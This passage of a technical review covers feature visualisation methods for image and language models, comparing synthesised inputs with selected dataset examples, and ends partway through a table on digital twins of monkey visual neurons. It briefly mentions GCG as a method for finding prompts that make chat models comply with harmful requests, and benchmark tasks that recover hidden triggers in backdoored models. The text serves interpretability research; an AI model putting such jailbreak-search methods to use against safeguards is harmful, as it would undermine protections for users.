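In the antelope example, suppose the rival "impala" has an activation of 0 for landscapes, 2 for impalas and 1 for hartebeests. With $\beta = \ln 20$ and $\eta = \ln 2$, the share of hartebeests in the images rises from 36% to 60%, and the share of impalas falls from 32% to 13%. The only change to the sampling loop would be to replace $\beta s(\hat{x}_0)$ with $\beta s(\hat{x}_0) - \sum_j \eta_j h_j(\hat{x}_0)$.

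If a rival stays below its limit anyway, its $\eta_j$ is zero and it drops out of the exponent, so a long list of rivals would not by itself do harm. But the limits apply to averages, so a single sample could still activate a rival strongly. If units can have negative activations, the exponent also keeps increasing as a rival with nonzero $\eta_j$ falls below zero, as it does with plain subtraction, though the prior makes extreme images rare.

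Zhou and colleagues steered samples towards both a feature and a written description of a great white shark. In four published samples, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the score for matching the description rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed completely. Strong terms for suppressing rival concepts could likewise replace an image's content while leaving the target's activation almost unchanged.

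### Whose content is it?

Fel et al. and Görgün et al. both object that, with a generative prior, one cannot tell which parts of an image come from the network under study and which come from the generator. Photographs rarely show a dog's ears without its head, so a generator trained on them may add the rest of the dog even if the unit responds only to ears. A reader would then conclude that the unit detects dogs.

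Zhou and colleagues accept part of this. They repeated their test with a diffusion model trained only on human faces, and one quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. The other barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74, so a score for picture quality may not reveal that the prior is unsuitable. They conclude that one should interpret the images relative to the chosen prior, and add that a natural prior can hide unnatural patterns that influence the network.

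One reply is that weaker priors also contribute content. A smoothness penalty amounts to assuming that natural images are blurred, and MACO takes its magnitudes from photographs. The objection also applies to VITAL, even though it has no generator. Its class images match the activations of real photographs, including those of any background that the photographs share. Without relevance weighting, the loss does not measure whether the target uses that background.

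A more useful reply is to generate images from the same diffusion model with and without guidance and look for what changes. By the formula for $q_\beta$, the ratio $q_\beta(x)/p(x)$ depends only on the activation, so whatever guided and unguided samples have in common comes from the prior. Zhou and colleagues made 2,000 images at each of several guidance strengths for one feature. As the average activation rose from almost zero to 6, 10 and 16, a measure of distance from the unguided images rose from 0.3 to 30, 49 and 65.

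This comparison rules out that the unit has no effect on the generator's output, but it does not show whether the unit detects ears or whole dogs' heads. Guidance towards ears also makes dogs' heads more common, because the two occur together in natural images. Synthesising images for the same unit with several unrelated priors would help, since a head that appears with only one of them probably comes from that prior. Another check is to cover the head in the finished image and measure whether the activation falls.

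## Synthesising text for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Gradient ascent makes small changes to an input, such as turning a green pixel slightly redder. It can't move the word "green" slightly towards "red" because there is no text between two tokens, so it must be adapted before it can produce text.

### Searching between tokens

The first layer of a language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Activations change smoothly with the embedding, so gradient ascent works on embeddings as it does on pixels. However, the resulting vector may not match any token's embedding.

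*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap for 924 neurons of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. The optimised vectors activated their neurons at 42.5 on average, while the best real word for each neuron reached only 1.28. The average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and the nearest word was 0.124, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. "Sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, another word activated the neuron more than the nearest word did, so the nearest word is a poor guide to what a neuron responds to.

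Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, but they concede that the vectors may be adversarial, like the noise that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper, because the search had no prior. The search worked better with groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they chose the 250 neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum for any word, and optimised one vector for the whole group. The word nearest to this vector was the original word in 67% of cases.

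Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had already found a way to steer the search back to real tokens. They fed the network a blend of tokens with weights

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((\log q + g)/\tau\big)$$

where $q$ is an adjustable probability for every token in the vocabulary, $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during the search. Leaving out the noise, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 keep those weights at $\tau = 1$, but get 0.98 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.1$. By the end, the blend is almost a single token.

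This method, called Gumbel-softmax, worked on a small network trained on image captions. The five-word sequence from the captions that most strongly activated the output unit for the word "race" was about horses. The synthetic sequence "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" activated the unit more and showed that the unit also responds to motorbikes.

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried the same method on BERT. They started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, but the text soon became gibberish, and some runs ended with a lower activation than they started with. They traced the failures to two causes. In one run, "hands" was the best word for its position, but it had little weight in the early blend, and the search excluded it as the temperature fell. In another case, the word "for" activated a neuron strongly while words with similar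 embeddings did not, so the gradient computed nearby did not point towards it. When the result is gibberish, a reader can't tell whether the neuron responds to something strange or the search failed.

### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, avoided blends altogether. In their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), every prompt consists of real tokens, and the gradient only suggests which tokens to swap. They took the swaps from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding prompts that make chat models comply with harmful requests, and added a preference for fluent text. The score of a prompt $t$ with $n$ tokens is

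$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $f(t)$ is the target's activation and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The average of $-\log p$ is the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. In 12-token stretches of ordinary text it averaged 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as reasonably normal.

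The penalty is a prior on text. The score equals $f(t) + (\lambda/n)\log p(t)$, so the text that maximises it also maximises $p(t)\,e^{(n/\lambda) f(t)}$. Energy-guided diffusion draws samples from a distribution of this form, while EPO searches for the single best prompt.

The search runs as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
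2. For each prompt, compute the gradient $\nabla_e L_\lambda$ with respect to the embedding at every position. The estimated gain from replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is $(e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla_e L_\lambda$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are their embeddings.
3. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
4. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with a promising one.
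5. Run the model on all 256 candidates to get their true activations and cross-entropies.
6. For each $\lambda$, keep the candidate with the highest score, and return to step 2.

The algorithm runs for 300 rounds. Step 5 is necessary because a swap is a large change and the gradient is accurate only for small ones. Every 30 rounds, the algorithm discards all prompts but one and rebuilds the set from it, which helps it leave dead ends.

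The result is a frontier of prompts, along which higher activation always means lower fluency. For one neuron in the open language model Pythia-12B, "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" had an activation of 10.13 and a cross-entropy of 7.68. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" had an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The second prompt scores higher than the first only when $\lambda$ is above 0.66. Nobody knows beforehand which value of $\lambda$ will give the most informative text, so it helps to have prompts for the whole range.

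The same neuron responded to "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and combinations such as "ie for example" activated it strongly. Thompson and colleagues compared the prompts with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most in 500 million tokens of text. At a cross-entropy of 4, the synthetic prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher. But results varied widely between runs, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs from different starting points. The prompts also showed only what activated the neuron most strongly, while many unrelated texts produced activations of up to 5. For a neuron in an earlier layer, EPO's prompts produced higher activations than the best passage but didn't make it any clearer what the neuron responded to. They contained list numbers, words for components and the word "depending".

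The advantage of synthesised prompts over real text also depends on how strange the prompts are allowed to be. For random directions in seven layers, EPO reached the highest values when fluency did not matter. When the cross-entropy had to stay below 6, the best passages from 100 million tokens of real text reached slightly higher values than EPO.

### Text for sparse autoencoder features

*Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of EPO to features of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. The first attempt on a feature related to legalisation produced a prompt that activated it more than any passage in about 3 million tokens. Another feature had seemed to represent prohibition, but the prompts synthesised for it were mostly about meetings, so Shabalin and colleagues decided that their first reading was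 wrong. Some other prompts only repeated one word or strung obscenities together.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 715 tasks, 205 of which require fluent text that activates a given feature. The paper also introduces two extensions of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically uses GPT-4o to write new variations on the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activations, plus a random selection of others, and uses a text diffusion model to fill in the rest. Both can change several tokens at once, which matters when no single-token swap improves the score.

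The table shows the share of features for which each method reached a higher activation, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The detailed results cover 102 features of Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Beats EPO | Beats the top dataset passages |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 57% | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60% | 97% |
| GCG | 6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o alone | 3% | 17% |

GPT-4o was given the top passages and a written description of each feature, but its text rarely activated the feature as strongly as those passages did. Descriptions can be misleading. For example, one feature fired mostly on the number "1", but its description did not make this clear. The top passages for another feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past.

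These win rates are more reliable than the average activations that Graham and colleagues also publish. They divided each activation by the maximum in the dataset, so no dataset passage should score above 1 if both numbers were measured in the same way, yet one has a value of 35. The win rates are for the highest activation at any one token. When the goal was a high average over the whole text, EPO beat the passages for only 67% of features, and EPO-Inpainting for only 50%.

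In 500 of the other tasks, the aim is to rewrite one sentence of a story so that a different word becomes the likely continuation. EPO sometimes raised its score through shortcuts. It simply inserted the desired word in 8 of 20 sampled stories, and in a story about a healthcare plan that economists might find "rash", it added "shingles", which suggests the skin condition instead. The last ten tasks use models with a hidden trigger. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a longer one, probably because a partly correct password earns no reward.

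Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their method grows prompts from several starting points by adding tokens that the model considers likely. It then swaps tokens, alternating at random between replacements suggested by the gradient and by the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that they don't all become variations on one prompt. The method reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of features and than EPO for 78.6%. The comparison puts EPO at a disadvantage because EPO ran for 50 rounds instead of the original 300 and also optimised for fluency, which the comparison didn't score.

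Cardoso and colleagues also tested how useful the gradient is for choosing tokens. Among the swaps shortlisted by gradient, the highest-ranked were hardly more likely to raise the activation than the lower-ranked, though they included a disproportionate share of the largest gains. This helps explain why runs from the same starting point can produce very different results.

### Whether fluency helps the reader

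Smoothness penalties make images easier to recognise, but Cardoso and colleagues found that adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not make its text prompts easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset passages). Ratings were about the same with and without the penalty, and in a separate test stronger penalties lowered the activations. For plain GCG, ratings correlated positively with activation (0.645). ADAPT's prompts got significantly better ratings than those from either version of GCG.

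The raters had an explanation of each feature and its top passages, so they could recognise a known pattern in a jumble of tokens, which is easier than working out an unknown one. Fluency may matter more to someone who has only the prompt. Graham and colleagues value fluency because fluent text is more likely to occur when people use the model.

### Adding rivals to the score

None of these methods penalises competing units inside the model. For output tokens, however, Thompson and colleagues used a contrastive version of EPO that maximises the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. They also rejected prompts containing the target word, since the search otherwise tended to repeat it. For "dog", one result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", after which "dog" was the most likely next token. The story tasks similarly subtract the original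 word's logit from the desired word's logit.

For hidden units, researchers have combined features only to activate them together. Shabalin and colleagues, and later Cardoso and colleagues, used a score of the form $(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1})^{10}$, which favours balance between the activations $a$ and $b$. Activations of 5 and 5 score 5,120, while 10 and 0 score 10.

A penalty on a set $R$ of rivals could enter EPO's score as

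$$f_i(t) - \mu\sum_{j \in R}\max(0, f_j(t)) - \lambda\,C(t)$$

where $C(t)$ is the average cross-entropy and $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the target is legalisation and the rival is drugs. A prompt about legalising cannabis might have a target activation of 8, a rival activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 4, while one about legalising gambling has 7, 0 and 4.5. With $\lambda = 1$ and no penalty, cannabis wins by 4 to 2.5. With $\mu = 0.5$, gambling wins by 2.5 to 1.5.

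The penalty would affect both the suggested swaps and the final choice among candidates. Its effect on the final choice is useful for sparse autoencoder features, because an inactive rival has no gradient and so can't influence the suggested swaps. If a swap activates the rival, step 5 detects this and lowers the candidate's score. One pass through the autoencoder gives the activations of all its features, so a long list of rivals would add little computation.

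A penalty on rival features should use each rival's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, because a rival may fire on a different token from the target. When Shabalin and colleagues tried by hand to activate the legalisation feature together with one for Wonder Woman, the legalisation feature fired on "weed" and the Wonder Woman feature on "Wonder-" just before it. A penalty applied only at the target's token would miss a rival like this. No one appears to have published a test of a rival penalty for hidden units in a search over prompts.

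### Synthetic prompts or dataset passages

Researchers usually run the model over a large body of text and read the passages that activate a feature most. Rare patterns may be missing from that text, and concepts that occur together are hard to separate. A search can construct combinations the text lacks, as it did with horses and motorbikes.

Searching a dataset is faster than running EPO when there are many features. An EPO run took about 200 seconds on one graphics card, so running it once for each of 16,384 features would take 38 days, whereas a single pass over a dataset can record the activations of all of them. Shabalin and colleagues recommend EPO for examining individual features during development. It also suits a newly found direction for which nobody has collected passages. Where passages exist, comparing them with the synthetic prompts can expose a wrong label, as it did for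 the feature that had seemed to represent prohibition.

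## Choosing real examples instead

The alternative to constructing an input is to run the network over a dataset and show the examples that activate a concept most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola represent concept $i$ by the set

$$X^i = \arg\max_{\hat X \subseteq X,\; |\hat X| = l} \; \sum_{x \in \hat X} h_i(x)$$

Here $X$ is a sample of the data and $l$ is a small number. The formula covers all sets of $l$ examples, but the sum is largest for the $l$ examples with the highest $h_i(x)$, so in practice one sorts the examples by this value and keeps the top $l$.

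The reader still has to work out what the examples have in common. In the digit experiment, the 7s in the grid for Concept 3 would fit "the digit 7", "a bar across the top" or "a diagonal stroke". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola chose diagonal strokes, which appear in both of the digits they were explaining. They had kept the number of concepts small so that the network would have to group digits by shared features. This makes "the digit 7" a less likely meaning, but it doesn't rule out the bar. A slanted 1 has a diagonal stroke and no bar, so its value for Concept 3 would help to decide between the stroke and the bar.

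### Advantages and cost

Choosing real examples needs no optimiser, so there is no search that can fail or end in noise. When a search over BERT's neurons produced gibberish, a reader could not tell whether the neuron or the search was responsible. Real sentences avoid this ambiguity, and real photographs contain nothing that a generator or smoothness penalty has added.

Selecting real examples requires a suitable dataset. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the training set may not be available, and that synthesis with a strong prior can work without it.

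Zhou and colleagues say that selecting real images takes too much computation to be practical. On one graphics card, they needed 4,252 seconds to scan ImageNet for the images that most strongly activate a feature, compared with 96 seconds to generate an image with EnergyDPS, their diffusion method, and 48 seconds with MACO. But a single scan can record the activations of every feature. Generating four EnergyDPS images per feature takes 384 seconds, so the scan is faster for twelve or more features. The scan also used about a quarter as much memory.

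### What the top examples leave open

When a unit's top image shows a bird on a branch, more photographs help to tell which of the two matters only if some show one without the other. If the nine strongest images all show birds on branches, the other eight don't help, but a flying bird or a bare branch among them would have.

A unit may also respond to several kinds of input, called facets, and the strongest examples may show only one of them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this can happen with the usual grid of nine images. In Zhou and colleagues' tennis example, the strongest activations came with a ball and the weaker ones with a green court, so a short list of top images would probably miss the court.

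One remedy is to collect a longer list of strong activations. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of polysemantic units, collects a unit's $k$ strongest activations and then groups them. A larger $k$ includes weaker activations and may capture more of the unit's concepts. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method for language models that stores a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and draws 15 at random, so that the sample does not consist only of extremes.

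Longer lists also bring in examples that have little to do with the unit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that name a unit from the images that activate it most strongly. When the number of images rose from 30 to 100, the score of a method that weights all images equally fell by 14% on ResNet-50. The scores of methods that give more weight to stronger activations fell by only 4 to 5%.

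A list of real examples can't include a trigger that is missing from the data. If a pattern occurs in one photograph in ten million, a random collection of a million photographs has about a 90% chance of not containing it. Synthesis can find such a pattern if the prior allows it.

### Thresholds and extremes

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a mathematical analysis of these biases. They treat selection as a cut-off: keep every natural image whose activation $s(x)$ exceeds $m$, and discard the rest. If $f$ is the density of activations among natural images, the share of the kept images that lie within a small distance $\delta$ of the cut-off is approximately

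$$\frac{f(m)}{\int_m^\infty f(u)\,du}\;\delta$$

High activations are rare, and even higher ones are rarer, so most of the kept images have activations just above the cut-off. For example, if activations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 3, about 83% of the kept images have activations between 3 and 3.5.

Zhou and colleagues prefer to weight every image by $e^{\beta s(x)}$, as in the distribution that EnergyDPS approximates. In the same example, suppose we choose $\beta$ so that the average activation matches that of the kept images, about 3.28. Only about 32% of the weight on images above 3 then lies between 3 and 3.5. The weighted distribution also includes images below 3, which the cut-off would exclude.

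When many images crowd just above the cut-off, the selection is sensitive to its exact value. A small increase in $m$ removes many of the candidates from which a researcher would randomly choose a few to display. With smooth weights, a small change in $\beta$ changes each image's weight only slightly.

Weighting does not help much if the dataset is small and $\beta$ is large. For a finite set of images, the weights are

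$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta s(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s(x_j)}}$$

For three images with activations of 10, 9 and 8, $\beta = 1$ gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but $\beta = 5$ gives the first image more than 99% of the weight. The selection then concentrates on a few images with the most extreme activations, much like a list of the top examples.

Zhou and colleagues' numbers for the cut-off come from a toy problem. They drew points in a plane from a mixture of four round clusters and gave each point a score between 0 and 8 that depended only on its direction from the centre. Of the points above the cut-off, 1.9% lay within 0.05 of it when the average score was 7, compared with 0.8% under the weighted distribution. Raising the average by 0.08 shifted 3.5% of the probability with a cut-off and 1.9% with weights.

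These differences are in the predicted direction but small. They do not support the stronger claim that tiny changes in the threshold produce qualitatively different visualisations. An activation just above the cut-off can also still be strong. In the normal example, only about one image in 740 exceeds 3. For the usual grid of nine images, the bias towards one facet is probably a greater problem than crowding.

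### Ranking by target minus rivals

Real examples can also be selected contrastively, by ranking them with any of the objectives used for synthesis. Ranking needs no gradient, so it works even when the other concepts are inactive. For example, Richert and colleagues picked the nine video frames in which a unit had its largest share of the total activation.

Suppose that four handwritten digits have the following values for Concepts 3 and 4:

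| Digit | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $h_3 - h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Slanted 1 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The two strongest examples of Concept 3 are the 2 and the 7. Ranking by the difference selects the 1 and the 7 instead, which makes the diagonal stroke easier to see. But it hides that some 2s activate the concept strongly, so the plain ranking is still useful.

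As in synthesis, subtracting rival activations from the target's can give misleading scores. An image that barely activates the target may rank first because a rival's activation is very negative. Setting a minimum for the target's activation and penalising only positive rival activations prevents this. However, if every image in the dataset that activates the target also activates the rival, ranking cannot separate them.

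### Pairing each example with a near miss

Another kind of contrast compares examples that activate the unit with similar ones that do not. It needs no list of rival units, because the non-activating examples show which content to discount.

FALCON, which Kalibhat and colleagues published in 2023, was an early method of this kind. According to *CoSy* (2024), FALCON takes crops of the images that activate a unit most and uses CLIP to find the five best-matching captions in a collection of about 400 million. It extracts concepts from those captions, does the same for weakly activating images, and removes the second set of concepts from the first.

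Bouanani and colleagues object that this removal is all or nothing. A concept may be partly relevant, and deleting it can make the remaining description worse. Only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, so FALCON turns to groups of neurons that are active together.

In their own study, published in April 2026, Bouanani and colleagues kept to single units. For each strongly activating image $x^+$, they searched the dataset for the partner

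$$x^- = \arg\max_{x:\; a(x) < \mu} \; \phi(x^+) \cdot \phi(x)$$

where $\phi$ is CLIP's numerical description of an image and $\mu$ is the unit's average activation over the dataset. The partner is the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. If a unit responds to cartons and many of its top images show a cat in a carton, the partners should show cats elsewhere.

#### Proposing better labels

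Bouanani and colleagues first tested whether the partners help a language model that can read images. They took the 200 features with the highest average activation from a sparse autoencoder for CLIP. For each feature, the model proposed three labels based on nine top images, shown either alone or beside their nine partners.

With the partners, the 600 proposals included 529 different labels, compared with 390 without them. To check whether the labels fitted, Bouanani and colleagues used another network to estimate how well each label matched each real image, and correlated these estimates with the feature's activations. The partners significantly improved the correlation for all but one of the language models tested. The largest gain was over 18%.

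#### Choosing among labels

Choosing the best label from a fixed list is a separate task. An existing method, SemanticLens, averages CLIP's descriptions of the top images and picks the label closest to the average. Bouanani and colleagues' extension, contrastive semantic projection (CSP), first removes what each image shares with its partner:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\big(\phi(x^+) \cdot \phi(x^-)\big)\,\phi(x^-)$$

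Both descriptions have length 1. $\gamma$ sets how much of their shared component to remove, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. CSP adds up the results for all pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label that best matches the total.

Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 units from each of two classifiers and two sparse autoencoders, with 30 pairs per unit. They used a diffusion model to generate images of the chosen label and measured how strongly the images activated the unit, as a percentage of its highest activation in the dataset. The table shows the averages, with $\gamma = 1$ for CSP.

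| Units | SemanticLens | CSP | CSP, with added labels from top images | CSP, with added labels from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 35.3% | 37.1% | 41.4% | 41.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.2% | 34.4% | 39.1% | 41.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, Top-K | 50.4% | 57.2% | 59.9% | 62.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, standard | 29.0% | 34.7% | 35.2% | 35.3% |

CSP did better than SemanticLens in all four cases. The weighting by activation cannot explain the whole gain, because on ResNet-50 the score rose steadily as $\gamma$ increased from 0 to 1. Adding labels from a language model helped further, but labels from the top images alone gave most of that improvement.

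One feature shows how the contrast works. Nearly all of its top images contained a spider, and other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". CSP's label, "spider web", activated the feature much more. The partners showed spiders and insects without webs, and the fifth-strongest image showed a web without a spider.

The advantage was less clear on real images. On the correlation test, CSP scored 24.2%, while a method that fits a linear model to the unit's whole range of activations scored 27.6%. Labels that produce high activations therefore do not necessarily describe weaker ones best. Bouanani and colleagues also did not ask people whether the labels helped them.

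#### When the pairs are too similar

CSP can remove part of the concept itself, as suppressing a near-duplicate does in synthesis. For a feature that responded to elephants, the partners showed other animals from the same habitat. CSP removed so much of what the animals had in common that it chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it chose "African elephant".

The same problem affected a test on photographs of skin lesions, where the average similarity between the activating images and their partners was 0.96. At that similarity, full removal leaves a vector with $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$ of its original length, while $\gamma = 0.5$ leaves 0.56. When the only labels were the dataset's eight diagnoses, full CSP had the lowest correlation of the five methods, 12.2%. CSP with $\gamma = 0.5$ and labels proposed from pairs had the highest, 25.3%.

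Pairs also depend on what CLIP can distinguish and on what the dataset contains. A small medical collection may have no image that differs from the original only in the concept. Bouanani and colleagues suggest generating the missing images with a diffusion model, which would combine selection with synthesis.

### Selecting by relevance

A unit can be very active in an image without affecting the network's answer. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) therefore selects the images in which a unit contributes most to a chosen prediction, a method it calls relevance maximisation.

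Layer-wise relevance propagation, which VITAL also uses to remove backgrounds, computes this contribution, called relevance. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 in one photograph but contributes 0.1 to the score for "dog", while in another it has an activation of 4 and contributes 2. Ranking the photographs by relevance rather than activation moves the second one to the top.

When images are ranked by relevance, the selection depends on the prediction. A unit for black eyes may help to identify both woodpeckers and cats, and selecting images separately for each class can reveal facets that a single list would miss. But a relevance ranking leaves out images that activate the unit without influencing the chosen class. Ranking by relevance is therefore better for explaining what the network uses a unit for, and ranking by activation for finding out what the unit responds to.

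Achtibat and colleagues also traced relevance backwards from a unit to the units that feed into it, which can help resolve the case of the bird and the branch. They summarised the top images for one channel in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, as "animal on branch". For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, the channel's relevance came partly from units for horizontal wood and brown, knobby textures and partly from units for colourful feathers and threads. Both the bird and the branch therefore mattered for this channel and this photograph. However, the researchers named the lower units by interpreting further example images, so the method moves some of the ambiguity to an earlier layer.

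### Showing only the part that matters

Cropping an image to the region that activated the unit removes much of the irrelevant content. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows why this is necessary in early layers. A vision transformer divides its input into square patches, and a sparse autoencoder feature in an early layer may respond to only one of them. An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

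The study showed the strongest patches alongside the whole images and used these displays to annotate about 6,600 features across three vision transformers. Early features that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to have clear patterns. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lay within a single patch, a condition that would have been hard to see from a whole photograph.

In later layers, a patch's activation can depend on the rest of the image, because the network has passed information between patches, so a crop may leave out the content that caused the response. Showing the crop and the whole image together avoids this. Achtibat and colleagues instead mask each image so that only the parts relevant to the unit remain visible. Neither method separates properties that occur in the same place, such as the colour and texture of a feather.

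### Prototypes and criticisms

A set of typical examples can make the data look more uniform than it is. *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) therefore supplements typical examples, called prototypes, with criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent poorly. The paper's method, MMD-critic, summarises a whole dataset, but one can also apply it to the images that activate a unit.

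MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of examples differ. If $k(x, x')$ is the similarity of two examples, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{mean} k(x, x') - 2\operatorname{mean} k(x, z) + \operatorname{mean} k(z, z')$$

where $x$ and $x'$ range over the dataset and $z$ and $z'$ over the prototypes. The method looks for prototypes that make this small. It then looks for criticisms using the function

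$$g(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{x'} k(x, x') - \operatorname{mean}_{z} k(x, z)$$

which is positive for kinds of example that are more common in the dataset than among the prototypes.

Suppose that eight of a unit's ten activating images show tennis balls and two show empty courts, and that the similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between them. With two ball images as prototypes, the squared discrepancy is 0.68 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.08. With one ball and one court, it is 0.68 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.18, so the method selects two balls. $g$ is then 0.2 for a court and −0.2 for a ball, which shows that the courts are underrepresented. A grid with two balls, plus one court labelled as a criticism, would show both the usual case and the exception.

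Kim and colleagues report that prototypes and criticisms helped people understand and reason about data in a pilot study. The prototypes also worked about as well as those from other methods in a classifier that gave each new example the label of its nearest prototype. Neither test involved the units of a neural network.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to units. Given a description of a unit, or part of one, it collects images that activate the unit but don't fit the description, and displays a random sample with the activating regions highlighted. If the description is "spider", an image of an empty web that activates the unit would be a candidate. These counterexamples are useful for testing any label, including one that came from a synthetic image.

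### Synthesis and selection compared

The two approaches have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is better evidence for an interpretation than either alone. Zhou and colleagues used one graphics card to measure the computing requirements listed in the table.

| | Synthesis | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | None for the search itself, though most strong priors come from real images | A large dataset similar to what the network processes in use |
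| Cost | 48 seconds per image with MACO, 96 with EnergyDPS | 4,252 seconds for a scan of ImageNet, which can cover all units at once |
| Confounds | Content from the prior, and noise that happens to activate the unit | Things that occur together in the data, such as spiders and webs |
| Coverage of facets | Can combine features in ways the data lack, but repeated searches often find the same facet | Top examples may show one facet; longer lists, grouping and criticisms find more, but only within the data |
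| Realism | From noise to nearly photographic, depending on the prior | Real inputs |

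## Tests on biological neurons

Neuroscientists have synthesised images intended to excite one neuron in an animal's visual system without exciting its neighbours. They can test such an image by showing it to the animal and recording the neurons' responses. An image that succeeds in the computer search can still have a different effect on the brain, whereas with an artificial network, one more pass is enough to measure exactly how selective the image is.

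### Digital twins

Gradient ascent requires calculating how each pixel affects a neuron's response, which nobody can do for a living neuron. Researchers therefore show an animal thousands of images, record how particular neurons respond, and train an artificial network, called a digital twin, to predict those responses. They then run gradient ascent on the twin.

A typical twin has a core that all the neurons share and a small readout for each neuron. The core is often an image classifier that already exists. The predicted response of neuron $j$ to image $x$ is

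$$\hat r_j(x) = g\big(w_j \cdot \phi_{p_j}(x) + b_j\big)$$

where $\phi_{p_j}(x)$ is the list of features that the core finds at position $p_j$, and $g$ keeps the prediction positive. Fitting the readout means finding the position, the weights $w_j$ and the offset $b_j$. The position marks the neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field to which it responds. Two neurons with the same preferences but different receptive fields respond differently to the same photograph. With a twin, one can centre the image on each neuron's receptive field before comparing them.

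Researchers usually fit a digital twin to natural or naturalistic images, then search for images that it predicts will produce unusually extreme responses. The twin may be least reliable on those images, so researchers need to test its predictions by recording from the animal.

### One site active and the rest at baseline

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, ran this test in macaque monkeys. They recorded from V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway. Each electrode defines a recording site and may pick up signals from more than one neuron.

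They had two goals. The simpler one, which they called "stretch", was to activate one site as strongly as possible regardless of the others, which is plain activation maximisation. The "one-hot" goal was to make one site highly active while keeping every other recorded site quiet.

An early account of the experiment, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, covers 75 sites in two monkeys. The core of the twin was an AlexNet classifier up to its third convolutional layer. They fitted and tested the readouts on responses to 640 pictures of computer-generated objects against unrelated backgrounds. For a target site $t$, the one-hot search looked for

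$$\max_x \hat r_t(x) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad \hat r_j(x) \approx b_j \;\text{ for every other site } j$$

Here $b_j$ is the baseline, the site's predicted response to the random noise from which the search started. In this version, a rival should stay at its baseline. Burg and colleagues describe the 2019 study's objective as suppressing the other neurons.

The monkeys saw each finished image for a tenth of a second at a time. The table combines data from both monkeys and covers the 62 sites whose responses stayed reliable from day to day.

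| Goal | Search failed | Target reached 95% of its highest response to the 640 pictures | Target exceeded that highest response |
|---|---|---|---|
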